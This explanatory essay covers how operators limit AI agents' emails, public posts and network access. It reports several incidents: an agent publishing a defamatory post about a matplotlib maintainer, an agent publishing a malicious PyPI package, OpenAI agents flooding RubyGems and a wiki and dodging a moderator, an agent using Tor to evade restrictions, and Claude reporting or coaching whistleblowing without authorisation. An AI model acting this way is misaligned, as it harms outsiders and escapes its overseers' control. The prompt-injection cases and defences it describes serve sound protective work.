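The law is much less strict than the consent test and mostly covers marketing. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a business send commercial email to strangers until they opt out. The email must accurately identify its sender, include a postal address and offer a working way to opt out, and the sender must honour opt-out requests within ten business days. The act also covers email to other businesses, and it increases the penalties for anyone who automatically registers multiple mailboxes for unlawful commercial email. Most of these rules don't apply to a thank-you note that sells nothing, like the one to Pike.

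Calls face stricter limits. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore generally need prior consent to use one, and for marketing calls the consent must generally be in writing. In June 2025, however, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that district courts hearing private lawsuits need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the act.

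The United Kingdom and the European Union generally require senders to get consent before sending marketing emails to individuals. Both make an exception that lets a business email existing customers about similar products if it gives them an easy way to refuse. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extends a version of this exception to charities writing to their supporters. The UK consent rule covers email to sole traders but not to companies, and EU member states set their own rules for email to companies. An agent that collects named people's addresses also has to comply with data protection law, even if they are work addresses.

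Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has also required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article doesn't specify whether a single outgoing email counts as direct interaction. Some companies impose a similar rule by contract. Anthropic's usage policy will prohibit bots disguised as humans from 12 November 2026, according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*. A message that discloses it came from an AI can still be unsolicited, as Pike's email was.

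### An agent that finds wrongdoing

A strict send policy could also stop an agent from warning outsiders about a serious crime. Suppose an agent sorting a company's files finds what looks like evidence that managers have hidden a dangerous fault in a product. It can tell the user, but the user may be one of those managers.

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic (2025) found that the model would frequently take "very bold action" in tests when users were engaged in egregious wrongdoing, it had access to a command line, and its instructions included something like "take initiative", as quoted by Willison. It locked users out of systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. BGR reports that Anthropic said such intervention might be appropriate in principle but risked error if the agent had incomplete or misleading information.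 The company advised users to be careful with instructions like "take initiative".

Anthropic's present rule is more restrictive. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its models, allows Claude to object, to decline to continue, and to use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has given it. For now, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting to outsiders. The company accepts that such reporting could be justified in principle once other options had run out. But it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, believes mistakes could do serious harm, and points out that society has not prepared for AI whistleblowers.

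The constitution's absolute prohibitions also limit what Claude does without requiring it to prevent harm by others. For example, Claude must never assist a bioweapons attack, but the prohibition doesn't require it to stop every such attack. Anthropic acknowledges that this has unattractive implications in some cases and accepts them to gain predictability.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, which covers the company's general-access models but not every specialised one. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which Claude took concerns to a company's leadership. A simulated version of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concerns. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on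 whistleblowing. Anthropic called the behaviour clearly misaligned. A policy on sending messages might not have prevented it, because the employee worked inside the company and could have taken the evidence out herself.

The case for letting agents report wrongdoing is strongest when the operator is the wrongdoer, because every internal channel then leads back to the people responsible. A regulator's tip line exists to receive reports from strangers, so the recipient's consent may not be an obstacle. Damien Charlotin, commenting on Schneier's post, argues that agents should sometimes contact third parties, for example to blow the whistle or seek legal advice. He thinks institutions will need to adapt to this, and has set up a contact point for agents with legal questions.

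The argument against such reporting rests largely on how often agents would be wrong. Suppose agents review the files of a million businesses, 100 of which are committing serious fraud, and that they recognise 95 of the 100 but wrongly suspect one honest business in 200. They would send 95 correct reports and about 5,000 false ones, so roughly 98 per cent of the businesses they accused would be innocent. Agents could require stronger evidence before reporting, but they would then miss more real fraud. An attacker could also plant false documents to make an agent denounce a rival. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher on the simulation study, objects even to well-meant reporting, and told the Bureau that the case was "clearly an example of AI out of control", even if the motives were ethical.

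An operator can allow some reports in advance by adding a compliance officer, an outside auditor or a regulator to the allowlist for specified kinds of evidence. That would help an honest company catch a dishonest employee, but a dishonest operator would leave those contacts off the list. Its agent could still refuse to continue, though under the present rule only a person could report to outsiders.

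## Writing to public places

Unlike an email, which goes to the addresses its sender chose, a public post can reach anyone, including search engines, other agents and computers that install software without human review. The author usually can't find out who has a copy. An operator deciding which public writes to allow therefore has to consider how far each kind spreads before somebody notices a problem, and how much of it anyone can undo afterwards.

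### Reach and reversibility

| Public write | Who or what receives it | How to undo it | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a bug report | Visitors, and followers of the report by email | Delete or hide the comment | The notification emails |
| Wiki edit | Anyone who opens the page | Restore the previous version | The edit in the page's history, and copies on other sites |
| Code proposal | Maintainers and followers, and also users if the project accepts it | Close the proposal or reverse the change | The discussion, and copies of the code |
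| Blog post | Subscribers, and anyone searching for the subject | Take the page down | Archived copies, quotations and summaries |
| Software package | People and machines that install it, some of them automatically | Remove it from the registry | Installed copies, and whatever they did when they ran |

The rows are ordered roughly from least to most serious, but the harm also depends on the content. A comment that gives someone's home address does more harm than a package that nobody installs.

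Wikis are the easiest to repair in principle because they keep every earlier version of a page, but someone still has to undo the edits. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents began posting lists of links on a dormant German wiki for software developers, and a moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, which would take one person about 36 hours to undo at ten seconds an edit. Willison recounts that the agents noticed a moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names that came last alphabetically.

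A web server sends a copy of a page to every computer that requests it. Deleting the page stops the server from sending more copies, but search engines, archives and readers keep the ones they already have. An operator whose agent has published a password by mistake therefore has to change the password, even if the post is deleted quickly.

Copies of a software package also run on the machines that download them. Many companies have systems that fetch and install the packages their software depends on whenever someone changes the code, so a new release can reach a machine without anyone choosing it. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) puts downloads of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, at about 130 million a month, which averages about 180,000 an hour. If an agent published a faulty release and the maintainers withdrew it an hour later, tens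 of thousands of machines might already have it, even if most downloads were of older versions.

### The matplotlib case

The best-known case of an agent publishing something harmful in ordinary use also involved matplotlib. The agent published a blog post, but it never got its code into the library.

matplotlib's volunteers had been dealing with a surge of poor contributions written with AI tools. They adopted a rule that any new code needs a human in the loop who can show that they understand the change. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, using a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, proposed a change to the library. Willison (2026) describes it as a response to a report of a minor possible speed improvement, which the project had labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal. He considered this routine.

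The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, and on 11 February it published a post of roughly 1,100 words about him on its own website. In the post, it accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, and claimed that he had rejected the code because he was insecure and afraid of competition. Shambaugh, who writes The Shamblog, says the agent also presented made-up details as fact. After its proposal was closed, the agent replied with a link to the post. In a second post, it listed lessons it had drawn from the dispute, including that research into a contributor's history can be used as a weapon.

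It later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online. The proposal, the attack and the apology all happened within one 59-hour stretch of activity, according to a follow-up on The Shamblog.

#### The operator's account

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. It had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched it between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator had assigned it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and propose the fixes on GitHub.

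By this account, the operator hardly supervised the agent, which set its own reminders to check for replies and look for new projects. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator says, the only reply was "you should act more professional".

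The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him, but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post went up.

The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. The file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to champion free speech and not to stand down when the agent was right. The only firm rule was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." This is a default-allow policy that prohibits only two things, and the agent has to judge for itself what counts as the first.

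A simple default-deny rule might not have stopped the post either, because the operator had told the agent to set up a website and blog often. That permission was far too broad for its purpose. The operator wanted the blog to follow the agent's work without getting messages from it, and a private log would have served just as well.

#### How independent the agent was

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human posed as an agent. These are one person's judgements, and he was the target of the post, but he sets out the evidence on each side.

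There is some evidence that the agent acted independently. It already had a blog it could post to. It wrote long, researched posts faster than a person could have, and their style reads like a language model's. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a different voice. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit someone trolling for fun.

However, the operator is anonymous and could have made up the whole account, including the personality file. Outsiders have no record of what the agent did apart from its activity on GitHub. The operator could have sent it instructions at any time during the 59 hours. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine, which makes further checking unlikely.

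Even if the agent acted alone, nobody knows who wrote the combative parts of its personality file. The file included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator claims not to know when some of the lines appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote several lines, the agent added others, and the operator then monitored the result only loosely.

Shambaugh argues that how independently the agent acted matters little to people in his position, because this kind of harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. It matters more for the choice of safeguard. If the agent acted alone, requiring a person to read each post before publication would probably have stopped this one. If the operator ordered the attack, the operator would have approved the post, and only the website's host or another outsider could have stepped in.

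The post had effects beyond the agent's website, and taking the post down would not have corrected them. According to The Decoder, about a quarter of the people who commented on the controversy took the agent's side. In another follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reports that the news site Ars Technica's coverage of the case included quotations fabricated by AI.

### A malicious package on PyPI

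Python programmers install most of their software from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry where anyone with an account can publish. In one security test, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. Anthropic told the agent it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, the agent found setup instructions that mentioned a nonexistent package and set out to publish a malicious one. It needed a PyPI account, which required a mailbox, and the first mailbox it tried required a phone number. The agent tried to pay for a number with credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a mailbox that PyPI would accept, registered an account and published three versions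 of the package.

The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. One was a security scanner that had installed the package automatically and leaked credentials, which the agent used to get into a real security vendor's database. Removing the package stopped new installations but could not undo the leak.

Anthropic disclosed the incident itself, so there is no dispute about whose agent it was. On 30 July 2026 the company described the case as closer to an operational failure, in which the model attacked real systems because it took them for part of a simulation, but it has since concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. In replays of the incident, clearer signs that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and only unambiguous evidence made it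 stop. METR, which evaluates AI models, has an agreement to investigate independently.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. But the agent could publish only because anyone can open an account and release a package within minutes, which is also true outside a security test.

### The RubyGems campaign

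RubyGems, the equivalent registry for the Ruby language, began receiving new accounts every two or three minutes and large numbers of junk packages on 11 May 2026, according to Infobae's *Todos buscaron al hacker durante cuatro meses* (2026). The next day its maintainers closed registration for about four days, which shut out honest newcomers as well as the agents.

Early counts of the malicious RubyGems packages were much too low. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported more than 500. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) puts the number for 11 and 12 May at over 2,000. It reports that the first package appeared on 5 May, five more in late May and another 83 on 18 June. Infobae mentions a security firm's count in the tens of thousands, which may include other junk or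 count every version separately.

The contents puzzled investigators because many packages contained pages from London council websites, such as calendars and meeting agendas, that anyone could have read directly. In May, Socket considered several explanations, including spam, an experimental worm and an automated scraper using the registry for storage.

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, published four months later by Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), attributed the campaign to agents inside OpenAI. The researchers worked from the public packages and had no access to the agents' reasoning. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. That evidence is weak by itself, because anyone can type those letters. The packages also resembled the work of agents on the German wiki that OpenAI has confirmed were its own. The June packages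 retrieved 49 of the same files, and 1,397 packages mentioned a page-fetching service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Willison (2026) found this resemblance the most convincing evidence.

OpenAI then confirmed part of the account. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). Infobae reports that, according to the company, the agents had been filling in spreadsheets and compiling reports in an environment without full internet access, and used the registry as a makeshift browser.

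The statement gives no package count, so attributing all 2,000 or more packages to OpenAI remains an inference, though a strong one. The same is true of the researchers' most serious finding, that agents tried to exploit an unknown flaw in RubyGems to steal the keys that let users publish packages. Infobae reports that OpenAI told the Journal it could not verify the attempt. The researchers say in TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* that the RubyGems team agreed the method could have worked under certain conditions, but found no evidence that anyone had used it successfully.

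It is also unclear when OpenAI learned what its agents had done. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that people in the RubyGems community told the researchers OpenAI had never informed them. OpenAI has since been searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases and has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026).

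RubyGems' own systems detect 70 to 80 per cent of the packages it eventually removes, according to its *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* (2025). The rest stay available until someone else reports them. The May campaign shows that an agent can do damage even with packages that nobody installs. The agents apparently wanted only to read some council web pages, but RubyGems lost four days of registrations and many hours of staff time.

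### Why read-only access leaks

A computer reads a web page by sending a request, and the receiving server can act on any request it gets. An operator therefore might not avoid these problems by letting an agent read the web but not write to it.

Each request has a method. By convention, programs use GET to fetch a page and POST to submit something, such as a completed form. A network rule that allows GET and blocks POST separates reading from writing only if the server follows this convention, and not every server does. For example, many emails contain a link that confirms a new account or cancels a subscription as soon as someone opens it, so an agent that opens the link just to see what is there makes that change.

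Web requests also send information out. If an agent searches for the name of a company that its operator secretly plans to buy, the search engine receives the name. A page's address can also contain text, and the site's owner can see every address that visitors request. An attacker can therefore use prompt injection to make an agent send private data to the attacker's site while it appears only to be reading. The attacker can then publish the data.

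Many sites let users read and write at the same address. A wiki serves pages and receives edits on one site, and a package registry may do the same with downloads and uploads. An egress rule, which decides which outside addresses a system may reach, can't allow reading while blocking writing if it lists only the site's name. A more detailed rule is harder to apply because most web traffic is encrypted. Unless the operator decrypts outgoing traffic, a network filter can detect which site the agent is contacting, but not the method or content of its requests. Blocking POST requests can also prevent legitimate reading. For example, one of GitHub's main interfaces for programs uses POST for both lookups and changes.

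The RubyGems campaign shows how this can fail. The agents didn't have full internet access, but they could upload to a package registry. They also fetched web pages through a separate service that automatically builds documentation for new packages. Something similar happened at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents in supposedly isolated tests began communicating with one another through an internal package service.

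Withholding passwords and tokens from an agent helps prevent public posting, since most sites refuse posts from visitors who haven't logged in. But some wikis accept anonymous edits, and an agent that can register accounts can get its own credentials. For tasks that need only a known set of documents, an operator can have a separate program download them and give the agent the copies. The agent can't submit a form on a saved page or reveal anything to the site that published it. However, it also can't follow links to pages the program didn't download.

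### Drafting first, publishing separately

If an agent may only draft in private, a separate program, rather than a person, can sometimes publish its drafts. The agent writes each draft as a structured proposal that specifies an action, a target and the text. The program checks the proposal and, if it passes, publishes it with its own credential, which the agent never sees. If the agent's own token could publish, the agent could skip the check.

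GitHub has built this separation into its agentic workflows, which run an agent inside a software project in response to events such as a new bug report. The project's maintainers write the agent's instructions in a text file and list in its header the kinds of output a run may request, with limits on each. GitHub's documentation calls these permitted writes "safe outputs".

Suppose a project wants an agent to read each new bug report and ask for any missing details. The maintainers permit one comment per run, only on the report that started it. The workflow then proceeds in stages:

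1. The agent runs with a token that can read the project but not change it. It decides what to ask and saves its comment as a structured request.
2. A separate job scans the request for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets or malicious code.
3. Another job, which has permission to write comments, compares the request with the limits in the header. It also cleans up the text, for example by disabling mentions that would notify other GitHub users.
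4. If the request passes, that job posts the comment.

Suppose a hostile bug report contains hidden instructions that get the agent to try to open a new report and to reveal a private file in its comment. The workflow blocks the new report because the header doesn't list that kind of output. The comment is harder to stop because its kind and location are both permitted, and the workflow will publish it unless the scan detects the leaked material. Code can easily enforce limits on the kind and number of writes, but judging what a text reveals or whether it is fair requires a classifier or a person.

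Changes to code follow the same route. The agent edits a temporary copy of the project, and a later job with write permission turns the edits into a pull request for the maintainers to review. In a public project, the pull request is itself a public write, and other GitHub users can often read the run's logs too. The agent therefore shouldn't have access to confidential material, even while drafting.

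Safe outputs control only the writes that pass through GitHub's workflow, so GitHub also lets maintainers limit the addresses the agent can reach. Maintainers usually set up these workflows for their own projects, so the people who receive the comments have agreed to have an agent there. The agent MJ Rathbun came to matplotlib from outside, and its operator would have had to build an equivalent check for its proposals, comments and blog.

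A program that checks an agent's drafts before publication has to publish exactly the text it checked. If the agent can edit the draft between the check and publication, it can pass the check with one text and publish another. The program should therefore take its own copy of the draft, check that copy and publish it unchanged.

The checks should also be stricter for content that spreads further. An operator might let a program post routine comments after an automatic check, but have a person read every blog post that names someone. For a software package, the operator could install it on an isolated machine and watch what it does, then wait a day before releasing it. Waiting only postpones the release, whereas the package on PyPI ran on 15 systems within about an hour of going public.

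## Enforcement through tools, credentials and network rules

A program that checks an agent's drafts before publishing them achieves little if the agent can publish in other ways. Operators block those other ways mostly by configuring ordinary software. They choose which tools the agent has, which inputs each tool accepts, which credentials the agent can reach and which outside addresses its machine can contact. These controls apply to each action in that order.

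### The list of tools

The operator lists the tools the agent can use before it starts. If the model requests a tool that isn't on the list, the application returns an error. If the list has no commenting tool, nobody has to judge whether a particular comment would be welcome, and instructions hidden in a web page can't add one.

But one tool often does several jobs. A GitHub tool that reads bug reports may also post comments on them, so the operator has to allow both or neither. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in which a language model picked the tools a task needed and removed the rest before the agent started. It stopped fewer attacks than rules that also covered the tools' inputs, and it interfered with more legitimate work.

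Operators also depend on what a tool's maker discloses about it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can ask for approval before it calls a connected app's tool that is labelled as having side effects. It always asks if the tool is labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This doesn't help with a tool that publishes text but has no warning label. An operator following default-deny would treat an unlabelled tool as able to write until someone had tested it.

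A product can also deny by default without restricting what its agents do to outsiders. *Deny-by-default ACL configuration* (2026), from the business-software company ServiceNow, describes a setting that controls which people may start an agent. The setting applies only to freshly reset installations, and older ones can keep broad rules that let existing agents run as before.

### The inputs to each tool

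When an agent has access to a tool, software can check the inputs of each request against rules. A rule might allow comments only on bug report 412, or emails only to one supplier. The check is mechanical, so the same request always gets the same answer, however persuasive the agent's reasons.

Such rules work well for inputs with a fixed form, such as a project name, a number or an address, but they can't check the meaning of free text.

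When a rule permits a website, the software should extract the site's name from each web address and compare the whole name with the permitted one. If it only checks that the address begins with "https://code.example", it will also allow "https://code.example.other-site.net", which belongs to someone else. File paths need similar treatment, because a path can start in a permitted folder and lead out of it.

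### The credentials within reach

A read-only token is a useful backstop because GitHub will reject any comment posted with it, even if the operator's own rules contain a mistake. But GitHub has no information about the agent's task, and a token that can comment on one report in a project can usually comment on all of them, so the operator still needs rules about tool inputs.

Where the operator keeps the token also matters. An agent that can run commands on a programmer's laptop may be able to read the logins saved there, which may permit far more than any tool the operator meant to supply. It is safer to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and keep the credentials outside it. A separate program then attaches the token to requests that have passed the checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks organisations that test the company's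 models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the keys for calling the model outside the sandbox in this way.

None of this limits credentials that the operator never issued, such as the password to an account the agent registers itself or the exposed token that several agents shared in AISI's July exercise. The operator can't revoke these credentials, so it has to stop the agent from reaching the site.

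### The requests the network permits

Operators usually enforce egress rules with a proxy, a program that receives all outgoing traffic and forwards only what the rules allow. The proxy checks the destination of each request, whichever tool or program made it. If the proxy can read the traffic, it can also check the request's method.

*Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "limited" mode in Codex's proxy. It permits GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally change nothing, and blocks POST, PUT and DELETE, even for sites on the allowlist. It also disables SOCKS5, a general method of relaying traffic, because the proxy can't inspect an encrypted connection to see whether the agent is reading or writing.

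A proxy can't check the HTTP method of an encrypted web request without decrypting it. To allow this, the operator has to make programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's own security certificate. The proxy can then decrypt each request, inspect it and encrypt it again before sending it on. Some programs don't work with this setup. The proxy also handles any passwords in the traffic, so the operator has to protect it well.

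A rule that blocks particular addresses leaves every other route open. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that one agent in AISI's July exercise used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around network restrictions on GitHub. AISI's security monitoring flagged Tor traffic leaving a test system. Under an allowlist, the agent could not have connected to Tor in the ordinary way unless someone had listed one of Tor's relays.

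### One task under a short policy

Suppose an operator asks an agent to find out why a free calendar library crashes on 29 February. The operator wants a fix saved on its own machine, and will decide later whether to offer it to the project. It has already downloaded the library's code into a sandbox and writes this policy:

```
TASK: find the cause of bug 412 in calendar-lib; save a fix locally

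ALLOW read_report  if project = "calendar-lib" and number = 412
ALLOW read_file    if the file is inside /work/calendar-lib
ALLOW save_file    if the file is inside /work/calendar-lib
ALLOW run_tests    if the folder is /work/calendar-lib

CREDENTIALS: none in the sandbox; the proxy adds a read-only token
NETWORK:     GET requests to code.example only

for each call the agent requests:
    if no ALLOW rule names the tool:     refuse and record
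    if the inputs don't meet the rule:   refuse and record
    otherwise:                           run it within the limits above
```

The policy blocks every action that its rules don't allow, and has no list of forbidden actions. It therefore blocks creating accounts, posting comments and publishing packages without mentioning any of them.

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read report 412 | Allow | Project and number both match |
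| Read the date-handling file | Allow | The file is in the permitted folder |
| Read report 398, which report 412 mentions | Refuse | The number doesn't match |
| Save a corrected file | Allow | The change stays in the sandbox |
| Run the tests | Allow | The folder matches |
| Comment on report 412 with the cause | Refuse | No rule names a commenting tool |
| Register an account on code.example | Refuse | No rule names a registration tool |
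| Publish a corrected package | Refuse | No rule names a publishing tool |

Blocking the agent from reading report 398 is a mistake in the policy. The report is public and probably useful, and reading it would bother nobody. The operator could reasonably let the agent read every report in the project, though this would expose it to more text written by strangers. Letting it comment throughout the project would be a much larger step.

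Running the tests is riskier than it appears in the table, because the tests execute library code that the agent has just edited. If that code tried to post a comment on the web, the tool rule would still allow the call, because the call's only input is a folder name. Even this narrow policy therefore needs a network rule. Here the proxy would block the comment, because posting it requires a POST request.

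### Shells and browsers

Many coding agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command they write. If the operator replaces the testing tool with a shell, the agent can run the tests in whatever way suits the project, but it can also write a small program that fills in a registration form, posts a comment or uploads a package. The tool rules still block the dedicated tools for these actions, but the agent can do the same things through the shell.

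No checker can work out in advance what every possible program will do. Searching each command for suspicious words would let the operator catch some careless attempts but miss others, because the same request can be written in countless ways and a harmless-looking command can start a script saved earlier.

The network rule has to enforce the policy instead, because the proxy receives the request whatever program sends it. OpenAI applies Codex's destination rules to scripts, programs and any further processes that a command starts. This works only if all traffic leaving the sandbox has to go through the proxy. Many programs use a proxy only because of a setting, which an agent with a shell can change. The operator therefore has to block direct connections with a rule enforced outside the sandbox, where the agent can't remove it.

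An agent that operates a browser by sight poses a different difficulty, because its requests are clicks at points on the screen and typed text. A click halfway down the page might open a menu or publish a post, and the coordinates don't show which. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't yet cover such tools. They suggest that future rules could confine clicks to one region of the screen, but page layouts change, and a permitted region may later contain a different button.

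Network rules work less well for browsers than for shells, because many web pages send POST requests just to load their contents. The operator can let the browser visit a site without a login and accept that some pages won't work.

### Codex's internet settings

Codex is a widely used product that combines these controls. In the cloud version, OpenAI runs setup scripts with full internet access so they can install the software a project needs. The agent then runs with internet access off by default. The settings below come from OpenAI's *Agent internet access* as it stood in May 2026.

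Users who turn access on can start from an empty allowlist and add sites one by one. They can also choose a ready-made list called "Common dependencies", or allow every site. A separate setting limits the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests.

The ready-made list has about 70 entries, chosen because programmers often download software from them. They include GitHub, GitLab, PyPI and RubyGems, which also accept contributions from anyone with an account. The limit on HTTP methods is optional, and a user who picks the list without it restricts which sites the agent can reach but doesn't stop it from writing to them. An agent with a RubyGems account, for example, could publish a package there.

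OpenAI warns about a bug report with a hidden command that sends a private note about the latest code change to an attacker's server. Either limiting access to the ready-made list of sites or blocking POST requests would stop this leak, since the server isn't on the list and the command uses POST. Using both settings helps when the list allows too many sites, or when a site makes changes in response to GET requests.

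The setup scripts run with full internet access before the agent has control. If a script uses project files, changes the agent made to those files in one task could run with that access at the start of the next. An operator can avoid this by having a person review the files.

Codex also runs on users' own computers, where the commands it runs have no network access by default. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy for the company's own staff that allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so the agent doesn't have to contact each site itself.

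GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has a firewall with a recommended allowlist. Under changes announced in GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025), a project can add sites, drop the recommended list or switch the firewall off. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the agent's pull request, so the reviewer learns what the agent tried to reach.

### Progent: rules that follow the task

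Few operators will write a new set of rules for every request. Progent, Shi and colleagues' system, has a language model draft the rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent gathers more information. A program without a language model then checks each tool call. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the account and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the account name, the model restricts the Slack rule to that recipient. The agent then reads an email containing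 a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

At that point the attacker may fool the model that writes the rules as well as the agent. Progent deals with this by treating changes that loosen a policy differently from changes that tighten it. Write A(P) for the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. The system applies a new policy P′ without asking anyone only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

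which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If it finds one, the change needs approval. In the calendar example, allowing reports 412 and 398 instead of 412 alone would need approval, because reading report 398 is such a call. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink or stay the same.

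Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted attacks. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, which has ten scenarios. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

Those results came from runs that automatically approved every change that loosened a policy, to imitate a careless user. When the researchers kept the first policy unchanged instead, 2.5 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. With a person reviewing the first policy and each change that loosened it, no attacks succeeded, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject a malicious address. Only 6 per cent of the changes loosened a policy, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

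The researchers also tried three attacks on the model that writes the rules, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade an agent to choose a different hotel because, they argued, Progent can't be expected to stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate ones.

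*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that its updates may relax those rules after the agent reads hostile text. The solver now catches such updates, but a user can still approve them. The paper also criticizes Progent for not addressing attacks on the text an agent produces, and this matters more for public writing. For example, if the policy allows the agent to comment on report 412, Progent won't block an insulting comment.

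The tests also assumed an honest user and a hostile outsider. In AISI's exercise nobody planted instructions, and the agent chose its own way of reaching the goal. A rule that blocks registration would apply to that agent too, but Progent's figures don't measure how well it would work against an agent that keeps looking for gaps. Progent's standard refusal message includes the advice to "try other tools or arguments", which is useful when an attacker has diverted the agent from an honest task but is a bad response to an attempt to register an account. Progent can also end the run or ask the user after a refusal, and either would suit public actions better.

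### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text out of the plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that separates the user's instructions from everything the agent reads afterwards. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two language models.

One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only return information for the program to use. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the person named in some meeting notes. The program opens the notes, extracts the address and sends the report. A hidden instruction in the notes to publish the report on a blog has no effect, because the program has no step for publishing.

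The attacker could still plant a false address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this record before each tool call. A rule could block sending a confidential report to an address that came from untrusted notes, or require the user's approval first.

CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with what its designers call provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL affects usefulness and requires changes to the agent's internal design, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools. The figures for CaMeL and Progent don't show which is better, because the researchers used different models and measured security differently.

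CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start, but the steps for investigating a bug often aren't. The agent has to read the bug report before it can choose which file to open, and the file's contents determine the next step. CaMeL also treats the model that writes the program as trusted. If that model wrote a program that registered an account to help with the user's request, separating out untrusted text would not stop it, so the operator would still need a rule against registration.

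### When the barrier itself fails

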